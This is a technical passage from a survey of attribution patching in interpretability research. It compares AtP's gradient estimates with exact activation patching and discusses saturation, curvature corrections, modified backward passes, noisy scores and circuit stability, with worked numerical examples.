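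*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal version of the test. It computes some measure of an explanation's quality for the trained network and for B random ones, and takes as the p-value

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The suggested measure for attribution methods is the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions. This correlation is useful to know for AtP, but it is an odd statistic for this test because AtP is supposed to predict patching effects in every network. If random decoders are closer to linear than trained ones, AtP will predict the effects better in the random ones, and the p-value will be large because the approximation works. Testing a claim such as "the model reads the color from the bus" requires a statistic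 that measures the claim itself, such as the share of the total exact effect that falls on the bus.

The test is most useful for versions of AtP that change the backward pass, such as RelP and GIM. Plain AtP uses the true derivative of the metric, so its scores are guaranteed to depend on the later weights and to agree with the exact effect as δ shrinks. Neither is guaranteed with an altered backward pass, so those versions have to be tested by experiment. RelP takes its rules from LRP, whose maps kept their structure in the VGG-16 experiment but did well when Binder and colleagues blurred the top-scoring regions. If RelP's scores barely changed after someone randomized the decoder, that alone would not prove the method unreliable, but exact patches on the same random decoder would show whether the scores should have changed.

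## How far is the gradient estimate from the exact effect?

An output can depend heavily on an input and still have almost no slope at the input's current value. Saliency researchers call this saturation, and IG is meant to fix it. In the example from Sundararajan and colleagues, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope is exactly zero when x is above 1. The smooth functions in a language model usually keep a little slope, so the gradient gives a small score where the right score may be large. AtP has the same weakness because it multiplies the same kind of slope by δ. Comparing its estimate with the exact effect shows how large the error is.

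### One saturated attention weight

An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues note that when only one position's key changes, the softmax reduces to the logistic function:

M(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Here a is the position's score relative to the combined scores of the others, and M is its share of the head's attention. Suppose a visual token has a = 6 in the base run and a = 0 in the source run, so δ = −6. Its share falls from 99.75% to 50%, an exact effect of −0.498. The slope at a = 6 is only 0.0025, so the AtP estimate is −0.015, about 34 times too small.

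| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Activation patching (exact) | −0.498 |
| AtP | −0.015 |
| AtP with one second-order correction | −0.059 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | −0.488 |
| AtP-IG with five midpoints | −0.498 |

AtP-IG averages the slopes at 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6, which gives 0.083, and multiplies that by −6 to get −0.498. The single second-order correction adds ½M″δ², where M″ is the rate at which the slope changes, measured only at a = 6. M″ is tiny there too, so the correction adds only −0.044. Detecting the steep part requires evaluating the function further along the path.

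Swapping the two runs turns the underestimate into an overestimate. At a = 0 the slope is 0.25, so AtP predicts a rise of 1.5, which is three times the exact effect and more than any attention weight could rise. Exact patching of the top-ranked components catches overestimates like this, but an underestimated component can be important and still rank so low that nobody is likely to check it.

### Saturation and cancellation in AtP*

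Kramár and colleagues looked for such underestimates in Pythia text models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the ranking of components by AtP score with the ranking by exact effect. Many of the components that AtP ranked far too low were keys and queries whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot, which suggests saturation. Their improved method, AtP*, makes two changes.

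The first, the QK fix, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

estimate = (new weights − old weights) · ∂M/∂(weights)

In the example above, M is the weight itself, so its derivative is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 − 0.9975, which is exact. Doing this for every key and query takes less compute than two forward passes, and it accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

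The second change deals with cancellation. Suppose a component raises M by 1.00 through one route and lowers it by 0.90 through another, for an exact effect of 0.10. If AtP estimates the first route correctly but overestimates the size of the second by 10%, its total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the exact effect.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, then averages the absolute scores. Suppose the model has 28 layers and the second route runs through one of them. Dropping that layer gives a score of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 26 gives 0.01. The formula divides the total, 1.26, by 27 to get 0.047. This is still half the exact effect, but it is nearly five times the AtP score and moves the component up the ranking. GradDrop needs 28 extra backward passes,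 or about half that if the passes share intermediate results.

Kramár and colleagues describe how a component's direct effect on the output can cancel its indirect effect through later layers. A visual token has no direct effect, because the model produces its answer at the last position. But its indirect effects could also cancel each other, for instance if two heads push the answer in opposite directions.

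AtP* can still miss components, so it comes with a statistical bound on the effects of those it missed. Experimenters patch many random subsets of components and, for each component, compare the average change in M when the subset includes it with the average when the subset leaves it out. They then use a statistical test to bound the effects of all components below the top of the ranking. For example, they might find the smallest effect size that, with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 exceeds. The test assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, which is doubtful when neighboring visual tokens show the same object.

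In these experiments, plain AtP already beat every other tested method that was faster than exhaustive patching, and it did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text passages. However, the experiments compared rankings, and the paper does not report how close the scores were to the exact effects.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the scores themselves, in five families of text models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They start from the next term of the Taylor expansion:

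exact effect − AtP = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. The number δᵀHδ measures how fast the slope changes in the patch direction, and with only one variable it is M″δ². The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6 in magnitude, where L limits how fast H changes along the path, so the first term makes up most of the error for small patches. In the saturated example, the first term is −0.044 and the remainder is −0.439, so the patch is much too large for the first term alone to approximate the error.

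Zhang and Wang compared the patched component's local curvature, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function, with the curvature of M through the whole rest of the network. The second was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting AtP with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, much worse than uncorrected AtP. A neuron's output passes through every later softmax, normalization and MLP before reaching the answer, and any of these can add curvature.

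They turn the first error term into a reliability score, its size relative to the AtP estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |AtP|)

For the saturated attention weight, R = 0.044/0.015, or about 3, which is ten times the suggested threshold of 0.3. R correctly flags the estimate as unreliable, although the actual error is about 33 times the estimate. But if we swap the runs, the curvature at a = 0 is zero, so R is 0 even though the estimate is three times too large. R depends only on the slope and curvature at the base run, so it can miss curvature further along the path.

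On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose relative error exceeded 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. These figures imply that about 16% of all components had such errors, compared with about 3% of the unflagged ones. A large error is therefore fairly unlikely when the score is low, but a high score is only a reason to check the component further.

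The same term can be used to correct the estimate. The correction needs only the product of the Hessian H with δ, not the full matrix, which would have nearly 13 million entries for one residual vector in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ and differentiates the result, which gives Hδ. With this Hessian-vector product (HVP), the whole calculation takes about three times as much compute as AtP. For large patches, a multi-step version divides δ into K equal parts and corrects each one from its own starting point, which reduces the upper bound on the remainder by a factor of K².

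Zhang and Wang tested it on two relevant tasks. In name identification, the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the source run swaps the names. In factual recall, the model completes a factual statement, and the source run has a random token in one position. Their main error measure is the average error for the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects.

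| Model and task | AtP | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

Five-step IG removes most of the error on names but hardly helps on facts, and ten steps do no better on facts for the Qwen model (32.0%). This is puzzling because IG along a single head's path must approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Either the gradient changes very abruptly along the path, or something besides curvature makes the estimates differ from the reference values. Until we know which, the factual results are a poor guide to how well the correction works.

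A single correction step can also make the estimate worse. For name identification in Pythia-410M, it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced the error to 18%. One step usually helps, as it did for a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names. The head's exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but AtP estimated it at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The head was flagged because its reliability score was 1.32, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

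The cost comparisons need some care. Ten-step IG on one head at a time takes ten forward and ten backward passes per head, whereas an exact patch takes one forward pass and has no error. IG saves time only when all components move together, and then it no longer isolates one component. Zhang and Wang keep the second-order correction cheap by computing one product for all components and taking each component's share. That share also contains the component's interactions with all the others:

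share of component i = ½ δᵢᵀ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ

The isolated correction contains only the term j = i. With 1,296 visual tokens, the other terms could easily matter, and computing a separate product for each token would take more compute than exact patching.

The error also depends heavily on the kind of component. The median AtP error for attention heads was 4% to 7% in four text models. It was much higher for whole residual vectors in Pythia-410M (45%) and GPT-2 (42%), and for MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B (46%). The one-step correction reduced these three errors to between 14% and 16%. This pattern fits the warning by Nanda, repeated by Kramár and colleagues, that AtP may do worse on coarse components because replacing them is a larger change. Residual vectors are the natural unit for testing whether a visual token matters, but they are among the components whose effects AtP estimates least accurately.

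### Changing the backward pass

Like AtP, RelP and GIM take little compute, but they use something other than the true gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) multiplies δ by a coefficient from LRP. In a transformer, LRP's rules mostly amount to treating certain quantities as constants in the backward pass: the attention weights, the denominator in each normalization, and the factor by which an activation function scales its input. Where two signals are multiplied together, LRP splits the credit equally between them.

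The RelP paper compares RelP with AtP on name identification in eight text models, including Qwen2-7B, by correlating each method's scores with exact effects over 100 prompt pairs. RelP beat AtP most clearly on residual vectors and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for AtP. A few very wrong scores can greatly lower a Pearson correlation, so 0.006 does not mean that every AtP score was useless, but it does mean that AtP's ranking of those outputs is unreliable.

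RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it assigns no effect to the score a in the saturated example, although the exact effect is −0.498. A visual token can influence the answer through the information that heads copy from it or by drawing attention away from other tokens, and RelP captures only the first. Its good results on text suggest that this omission is often tolerable, but questions about where the model attends in a picture may depend on the second kind of influence.

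GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) was developed for a different problem. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If one of the first two positions loses its attention score, the softmax moves the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The gradient behaves the same way:

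∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Here sⱼ is the attention weight on position j, and gⱼ is the derivative of M with respect to that weight. When all the heavily weighted positions carry similar information, the differences gⱼ − gₖ vanish and so does the gradient. This could easily happen with two neighboring visual tokens on the same red bus.

Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. To keep the gradient from vanishing, GIM uses a flatter softmax in the backward pass, which gives more weight to positions with different information. It also treats the normalization denominator as a constant and halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply. In their example of the halving, a product equals 20X² and X falls from 3 to 0. The product falls by 180, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 360, so halving it gives the right answer.

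But halving the gradient is correct only when X falls to zero. If X falls from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8. The ordinary gradient predicts 12, and the halved one predicts 6. With GIM, AtP is therefore no longer guaranteed to become accurate as δ shrinks.

### Why the rankings disagree

In the three-position example, the exact effect of removing either score on its own is zero, and AtP correctly estimates it as zero. GIM gives both positions credit because removing them together would change the output. The two methods estimate different quantities, so which one looks better depends on the test.

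Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieves the best results on the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether sets of connections in text models form faithful circuits. Exact single-component effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because two positions could each score zero and be left out even though the circuit fails when both are missing. Zhang and Wang measured errors on single heads and found GIM significantly worse than AtP on 12 of 13 model-and-task pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, GIM's error was 31% for names and 71% for facts. In another comparison, which covered Pythia-410M heads in general and not just the top five, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM can apparently improve the many small scores while distorting the few large ones.

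Two measures of faithfulness can disagree. The benchmark's first measure builds circuits from the connections with the highest signed scores and averages the share of performance they recover at different sizes. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The second measure picks connections by absolute score and records how far the circuit is from the full model, so lower is better. For names in Gemma-2-2B, AtP-IG scored best on the first measure, with 3.29 against 2.15 for the five-step second-order correction and 1.28 for AtP. On the second measure, AtP did best of the four methods Zhang and Wang compared. Elsewhere, the five-step correction did better than AtP and AtP-IG on both measures in five of six settings, so accurate scores usually help to build a circuit.

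The error on single components is the relevant error for a claim such as "replacing this visual token would change the answer". A claim that a set of tokens and heads is enough to produce the answer requires a faithfulness test, even if the individual scores are accurate.

### Learning the error from a few exact patches

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (October 2026) found patterns in AtP's errors. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The errors on one prompt also tended to have the same sign, and a component's error tended to recur on other prompts of the same task. Their method, Guided-AP, measures the effects of some components exactly and uses the errors it finds to adjust the estimates for the rest.

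On a single prompt, the method first patches a small sample of components, drawn evenly from those with small and large AtP scores. It adds the sample's median error to every unchecked score and uses the remaining exact patches to check the largest scores. With 256 exact patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on three language tasks, compared with using the same running time only to check the largest scores. On Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%.

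The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from only the largest scores and applied it to the rest, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

The version that learns across prompts had both the largest gain and the worst failure. It measures each head's average error on calibration prompts, then adds that error to the head's average AtP score on new prompts. This cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% on name identification in Qwen2.5-7B, which is closely related to Qwen2.5-VL's decoder.

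Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured each head mainly on the calibration prompts where its AtP score was high, and its error there may be unusual. Suppose a head's true average error is 0.1, but its average error on the measured prompts is 0.3. Adding 0.3 to its average score overshoots and leaves an error of 0.2, twice the original. An adjustment helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true average error.

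The single-prompt version seems easier to adapt to visual tokens, since tokens from one image could share an error just as neurons do. The other version depends on a component keeping the same role across prompts. Attention heads may do this, but the 500th visual token can represent a wheel in one photograph and sky in another. Both points are inferences, because the experiments used only text.

### A check on robot models

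*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) compared AtP with exact patching in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and kept the images the same. They patched attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements.

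They first scored the layers with AtP, using 10,000 samples of robot demonstrations, and then patched a selection of layers exactly. For GR00T, the AtP scores and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946, so the conclusion that language matters most in its early layers holds. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In four of its layers, AtP gave scores close to zero for reversed directions, while exact patching found strongly negative effects, dozens of times larger in magnitude. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097.

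Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the later layers of π0.5, possibly with a threshold or saturation. The metric also adds curvature, because it is the squared difference between predicted and demonstrated movements, which is flat where the two match. The study can't separate these causes because the two models differ in many ways, but it shows that good agreement in one multimodal model is no evidence of good agreement in another. It didn't test how accurate AtP is for visual tokens, since it never changed the images or patched a visual token.

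### Larger patches on visual tokens

The error rates above come from text or from changes to a written instruction. Their implications for visual tokens are derived from the formulas, and the percentages may not carry over.

As long as the first error term dominates, the relative error of AtP grows in proportion to the length of δ, because the estimate scales with ‖δ‖ and the error with ‖δ‖². In the example of the red and blue bus photographs, ‖δ‖ is 40 on the bus and 4 elsewhere. If the curvature relative to the slope is similar everywhere, the relative error is ten times as large on the bus, so the scores are least reliable for the tokens of most interest.

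Replacing the whole image makes δ large at almost every token. The closest measurement on text is from Zhang and Wang, who found a median error of 7.4% for heads in Gemma-2-2B when the source run had one random token, and 16.1% when the activations came from a different prompt. When they swapped phrases several tokens long, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the one-step correction still removed 54% of AtP's error in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. They list larger changes of this kind as future work, and an image pair can change hundreds of tokens, far more than these swaps did.

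Normalization can make the gradient estimate miss much of a large change. Before each attention or MLP block, the decoder rescales the residual vector to a standard size. Suppose a two-number vector is (1, 0) in the base run and (0, 1) in the source run, and normalization divides it by its length. The true change after normalization is (−1, 1). The gradient estimate is (0, 1), because at the base run a small change in the first number affects only the length, which normalization removes. If M is the first number after normalization, AtP gives 0 and the exact effect is −1.

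A token from an unrelated photograph may well have a residual vector of similar length but very different direction, as in this example. Nanda recommended treating the denominator as a constant, which gives the exact answer here. Kramár and colleagues expected this approach to help most with residual vectors but did not test it. RelP and GIM both use it.

Attention also causes errors when a token's weight is near zero. If a head spread its attention evenly over 1,296 visual tokens, each would get less than 0.1%, so most tokens are on the flat bottom of the logistic curve. In this region, changing a token's attention score by Δ multiplies its weight by about e^Δ, whereas AtP predicts a factor of 1 + Δ. For Δ = 0.1, the factors are nearly equal, at 1.105 and 1.1. For Δ = 3, the weight becomes 20 times as large, but AtP predicts 4 times. For Δ = −2, AtP predicts a negative weight. AtP can therefore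 greatly underestimate the effect of a token that the model barely attends to in the base image but would attend to after the patch. The QK fix corrects this for individual keys, but it does not apply directly to a residual vector, which feeds many keys in later layers.

None of the studies discussed here compares AtP scores with exact effects for individual visual tokens. The experiment by Bhutani and colleagues on degraded pictures comes closest, but a ranking can pass their test even if its scores are off by a factor of two. A direct comparison would take little compute for images as small as most of theirs.

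## Are the scores noisy, and does averaging help?

The raw gradient map of a photograph usually looks speckled. The brightest pixels cluster loosely on the object, but many others are scattered over the background for no visible reason. In 2017, researchers explained how such gradients arise, found a way to smooth the maps, and showed that a barely visible change to a photograph could rearrange its map. AtP starts from the same kind of gradient, so its scores may look equally suspect.

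"Noisy" can mean two things here. A gradient can change sharply when the input changes slightly, and a score can change with the prompt or settings. A fast-changing gradient harms AtP only by making its estimate differ from the exact effect. Exact effects can also vary across prompts, and this variation determines how many prompts a study needs.

### Speckle and smoothing in image classifiers

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied gradients in networks with random weights. Their simplest networks had one input, one output and hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, and they computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, neighboring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, so the derivative at one input did not help predict the derivative at the next.

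The derivative adds up contributions from every path whose ReLUs are all active. Suppose half the ReLUs in each layer are active for any given input, and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. A ReLU that is active for the first input then has a 1/2 chance of being active for the second, so a path through L layers that is active for the first has a 1/2ᴸ chance of being active for the second. The correlation between the two gradients falls at the same rate, to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ after 24 layers. Skip connections slow the decline because they keep a path open past every layer. With skip connections but no normalization, the correlation falls by a quarter at each layer. When batch normalization also rescales the activations at each layer, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

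These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect. They were studying why deep networks are hard to train, so the connection to speckled saliency maps is an inference, though a natural one. Qwen2.5-VL has skip connections, normalization and smooth activation functions, which should all make its gradients less erratic than those of a plain ReLU network.

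Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked at a trained classifier. They moved in a straight line from a photograph to a copy with so little noise that people couldn't tell the two apart. The classifier labeled every picture on the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. They suggested that much of the speckle comes from these meaningless local swings, and proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the picture:

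smoothed map = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. A standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and using more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps. In 200 photographs, the smoothed maps looked more coherent than plain gradients or IG. But Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye, and they acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect what the classifier does. *AdaptGrad* (2024) pointed out that the added noise pushes some pixels outside their valid range, so the average includes gradients for invalid images, which introduce new noise.

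A map that depends on such local swings should be easy to disturb. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that a classifier had labeled correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 units. The predicted labels didn't change, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, for IG and for DeepLIFT, a related method that also uses a reference input. The random changes mostly left the overall shape of the maps intact. Deliberate changes of the same size altered the maps more, and in one photograph they moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it. IG was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

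### What a fast-changing gradient does to AtP

Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the gradient was wrong. The original and the altered photograph are different inputs, and the gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at each of them. The trouble is that readers want the map to explain the prediction, which didn't change. AtP has a more definite job, since it has to predict the exact effect of one patch. A small example shows when a rapidly changing slope gets in the way:

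M(a) = a + 0.1 sin(50a)

This function rises by about 1 for every unit of a, with small ripples on top. The ripples make its slope vary between −4 and 6, and the slope is 6 at a = 0. For a patch of 0.01, AtP estimates 0.060 and the exact effect is 0.058. For a patch of 1, AtP estimates 6 and the exact effect is 0.97. Both estimates use the slope at a = 0, but only the first is accurate, so we can't tell whether an AtP score is wrong from how fast the gradient varies alone.

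The direction in which the gradient varies also matters. A small change ε in the input changes the gradient by about Hε, where H is the Hessian. Ghorbani and colleagues used this formula to explain why saliency maps are fragile. H also appears in the main term of AtP's approximation error, ½δᵀHδ, but that term depends only on the part of the gradient's change that lies along δ. Suppose M = 2a₁ + 5a₁a₂, with (a₁, a₂) equal to (0, 0) in the base run and (1, 0) in the source run. The gradient changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), which would look like a completely different map, but AtP's estimate and the exact effect are both 2.

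Smoothing helps with ripples. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 around a = 0 gives almost exactly 1, which is a good estimate for the patch of 1. Smoothing does little for saturation, because most of the noisy copies stay on the flat part of the curve. For the saturated attention weight in the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 changes the estimate only from −0.015 to −0.024, while the exact effect is −0.498. AtP-IG follows the path of the patch, so it can handle both problems. With ten midpoints it gives 0.89 for the rippled function, reasonably close to 0.97. SmoothGrad needs just as many backward passes, so there is little reason to prefer it when a source run is available.

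### High-norm tokens and attention sinks

Speckle over visual tokens can also have causes other than rough gradients. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that large vision transformers produce outlier vectors for a few patches of plain background. In the largest DINOv2 model, an image encoder trained without labels, about 2% of the output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers first appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only the three largest DINOv2 models had them. OpenCLIP, which is trained on captioned images, and the classifier DeiT-III also had them.

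A simple classifier could identify an ordinary token's position in the picture 42% of the time, but an outlier's only 23%. On a test of recognizing aircraft types from a single token, outliers gave 79% accuracy and ordinary tokens 17%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole picture. When they trained the models with a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, called registers, the outliers disappeared. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the outliers without retraining, by editing the neurons that create them. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) also reports artifact tokens with short vectors, so vector length alone doesn't identify every artifact.

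Something similar happens in the language decoder. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that multimodal models give high attention to certain visual tokens unrelated to the word being processed. In one LLaVA-1.5-7B example, the same background tokens received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup". These visual attention sinks have extreme values in a few fixed dimensions, which are also extreme in the token that marks the start of every text. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if one of these values is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, such a value makes up at least about 10% of the squared length. Removing the sinks left the model's performance intact.

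None of these experiments used AtP, so the consequences for its scores are inferences. If a token is an outlier in both the base and the source image, its extreme values largely cancel in δ and do little harm. If it is an outlier in only one of them, δ is very long. Normalization then makes the estimate wrong in a way that depends on which image contains the outlier. Let an ordinary token be (3, 4) and an outlier (3, 40), and let M be the second number after we divide the vector by its length:

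| Base run → source run | Exact effect | AtP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → outlier | 0.197 | 2.59 |
| Outlier → ordinary | −0.197 | −0.005 |

The first estimate is 13 times too large, and the second is about 39 times too small. A background patch could therefore get a large score in an AtP map merely because it became an outlier in the source image. This can happen even if the two photographs look the same at that patch, because the rest of the picture may affect whether a patch becomes an outlier.

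But a high AtP score on a sky token can be correct. If the encoder has stored information about the bus there, replacing the token may really change the answer. We can distinguish this case from an error by running one exact patch on the token, but not from the heatmap alone.

Replacing a sink can also shift its attention to other tokens. Suppose a sink holds 60% of a head's attention and contributes almost nothing to the head's output. If the source-run activation at that position isn't a sink, the other tokens' share rises from 40% to nearly 100%, and their contributions grow by a factor of about 2.5. That is a large change to estimate from a slope. Kang and colleagues' result suggests that removing sinks does models little harm, but they measured performance, and a logit difference can change a lot before the answer changes.

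In transformers, gradient times input also gives some routes through the network too much credit and others too little. When a layer multiplies two signals x and y, each gets a score of xy, so the total is twice the output. When a layer normalizes a vector, the scores of the vector's entries add up to zero, because scaling the whole vector doesn't change the result. *LibraGrad* (2024) balances gradient flow to improve saliency maps. On one test with MLP-Mixer-L, an image classifier without attention, it raised the score of gradient times input from 61.8 to 79.3. A random map scored about 50 on the same test, and IG scored 60.1.

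This result doesn't apply directly to AtP, because AtP scores don't have to add up to the output. As with GIM, halving the gradient at a product is correct when the signals fall to zero but wrong for a small patch.

### Signed and absolute averages

Studies usually average scores over many prompts, which reduces random error well when the scores are signed. Suppose a visual token has no effect on M, but its AtP score on each prompt contains an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average over n prompts has a typical error of σ/√n, or 0.1σ for 100 prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rely on the same rule in *Beyond Patching*, where they average gradients over paraphrases of a prompt before looking for a circuit.

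Many people take absolute values before averaging so that positive and negative effects don't cancel, but then the errors can't cancel either. If the errors are Gaussian, their average size is 0.80σ, so averaging more prompts only brings the score of a token with no effect closer to 0.80σ. The table compares such a token with one whose true effect is 0.3σ on every prompt. The ± gives the typical error with 100 prompts.

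| Average over 100 prompts | No effect | Effect of 0.3σ |
|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | 0 ± 0.10σ | 0.30σ ± 0.10σ |
| Absolute scores | 0.80σ ± 0.06σ | 0.83σ ± 0.06σ |

The two tokens' signed averages differ by three times their typical error. Their absolute averages differ by about half their typical error, and separating them as clearly would take more than 2,000 prompts. The noise floor also varies between tokens, because a random gradient gives larger scores where δ is longer. A token with a long δ and no effect can therefore outrank a token with a real effect, however many prompts we average.

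Absolute values can still be useful. Smilkov and colleagues found that they made ImageNet maps clearer, and suggested this was because a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient while a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. The two would cancel in a signed average. With AtP, we can often avoid this by choosing the image pairs and the metric so that the expected effect has the same sign on every pair. If M is the logit for the base image's color minus the logit for the source image's color, patching in the source color should lower M whether the bus starts out red or blue.

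If the signs vary, we could score each image pair under two wordings of the question and average the products of the two scores. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the noise averages out and leaves the mean squared effect. However, both wordings use the same images and probably have similar gradients, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

Ordinary averages have the same problem. If the errors on any two prompts have a correlation of 0.1, the typical error with 100 prompts is 0.33σ instead of 0.1σ, and it never falls below 0.32σ, however many prompts are added. A hundred questions about one pair of photographs therefore reduce the error much less than one question about each of a hundred pairs. Averaging cannot remove an error that recurs on every prompt, so if the attention weight saturates each time, AtP still gives −0.015 after a thousand prompts.

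### Do the same components score highly every time?

Even exact effects vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every connection, or edge, between components of GPT-2 Small on individual text prompts. For each edge, they calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the size of the mean. The CV was about 0.5 for exact effects and often above 1 for AtP scores.

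Méloux and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the gradient estimate. But the AtP scores had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, and their coefficients of variation were higher only because their means were smaller by an even larger factor. Consistent underestimation, for example from saturation on many prompts, could contribute to this even without random noise.

Even with a CV of 1, the average over 100 independent prompts would be accurate to about 10%. The larger problem arises when researchers turn the averages into a circuit by keeping only the top-scoring edges. Many edges near the cutoff have similar scores, so a small change in the averages changes which ones are kept. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and used AtP-IG to find a new circuit each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which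 is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 across three tasks and three text models. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

Paraphrasing the prompts gave a much higher average, 0.799, but that test left out a grammar task. On the five combinations of model and task that both tests covered, the average was 0.43 for bootstrapping and 0.80 for paraphrasing. Freshly generated datasets gave 0.75 on the same five. The gap between bootstrapping and fresh datasets is odd, because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh dataset of the same size. The circuits' accuracy also differed. For name identification in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under bootstrapping and on 15% with fresh datasets. Something besides resampling probably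 differed between the tests, so the 0.561 average is evidence that circuits can be unstable, but not a general estimate of how unstable they are.

The settings mattered at least as much. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task where the model must complete a year with a later one, two versions of AtP-IG produced circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.086. One version averaged the scores and replaced activations with their mean, while the other took the median score and used activations from the source run. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so a faithfulness test would have given no reason to prefer either. When Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings together on GPT-2 Small, 464 of its 32,491 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but just seven appeared in more than 80% of them. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index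 is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their bootstrap results, one of eight combinations of model and task met this standard.

A stable result can still be uninformative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used AtP-IG to find the top 10% of components on each of 1,000 prompts for each of six text tasks. They formed a task's circuit from the components that appeared on at least half of its prompts, then did the same for individual MLP neurons. To test whether a circuit was specific to its task, they removed it and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing other tasks' circuits.

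| Unit | Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

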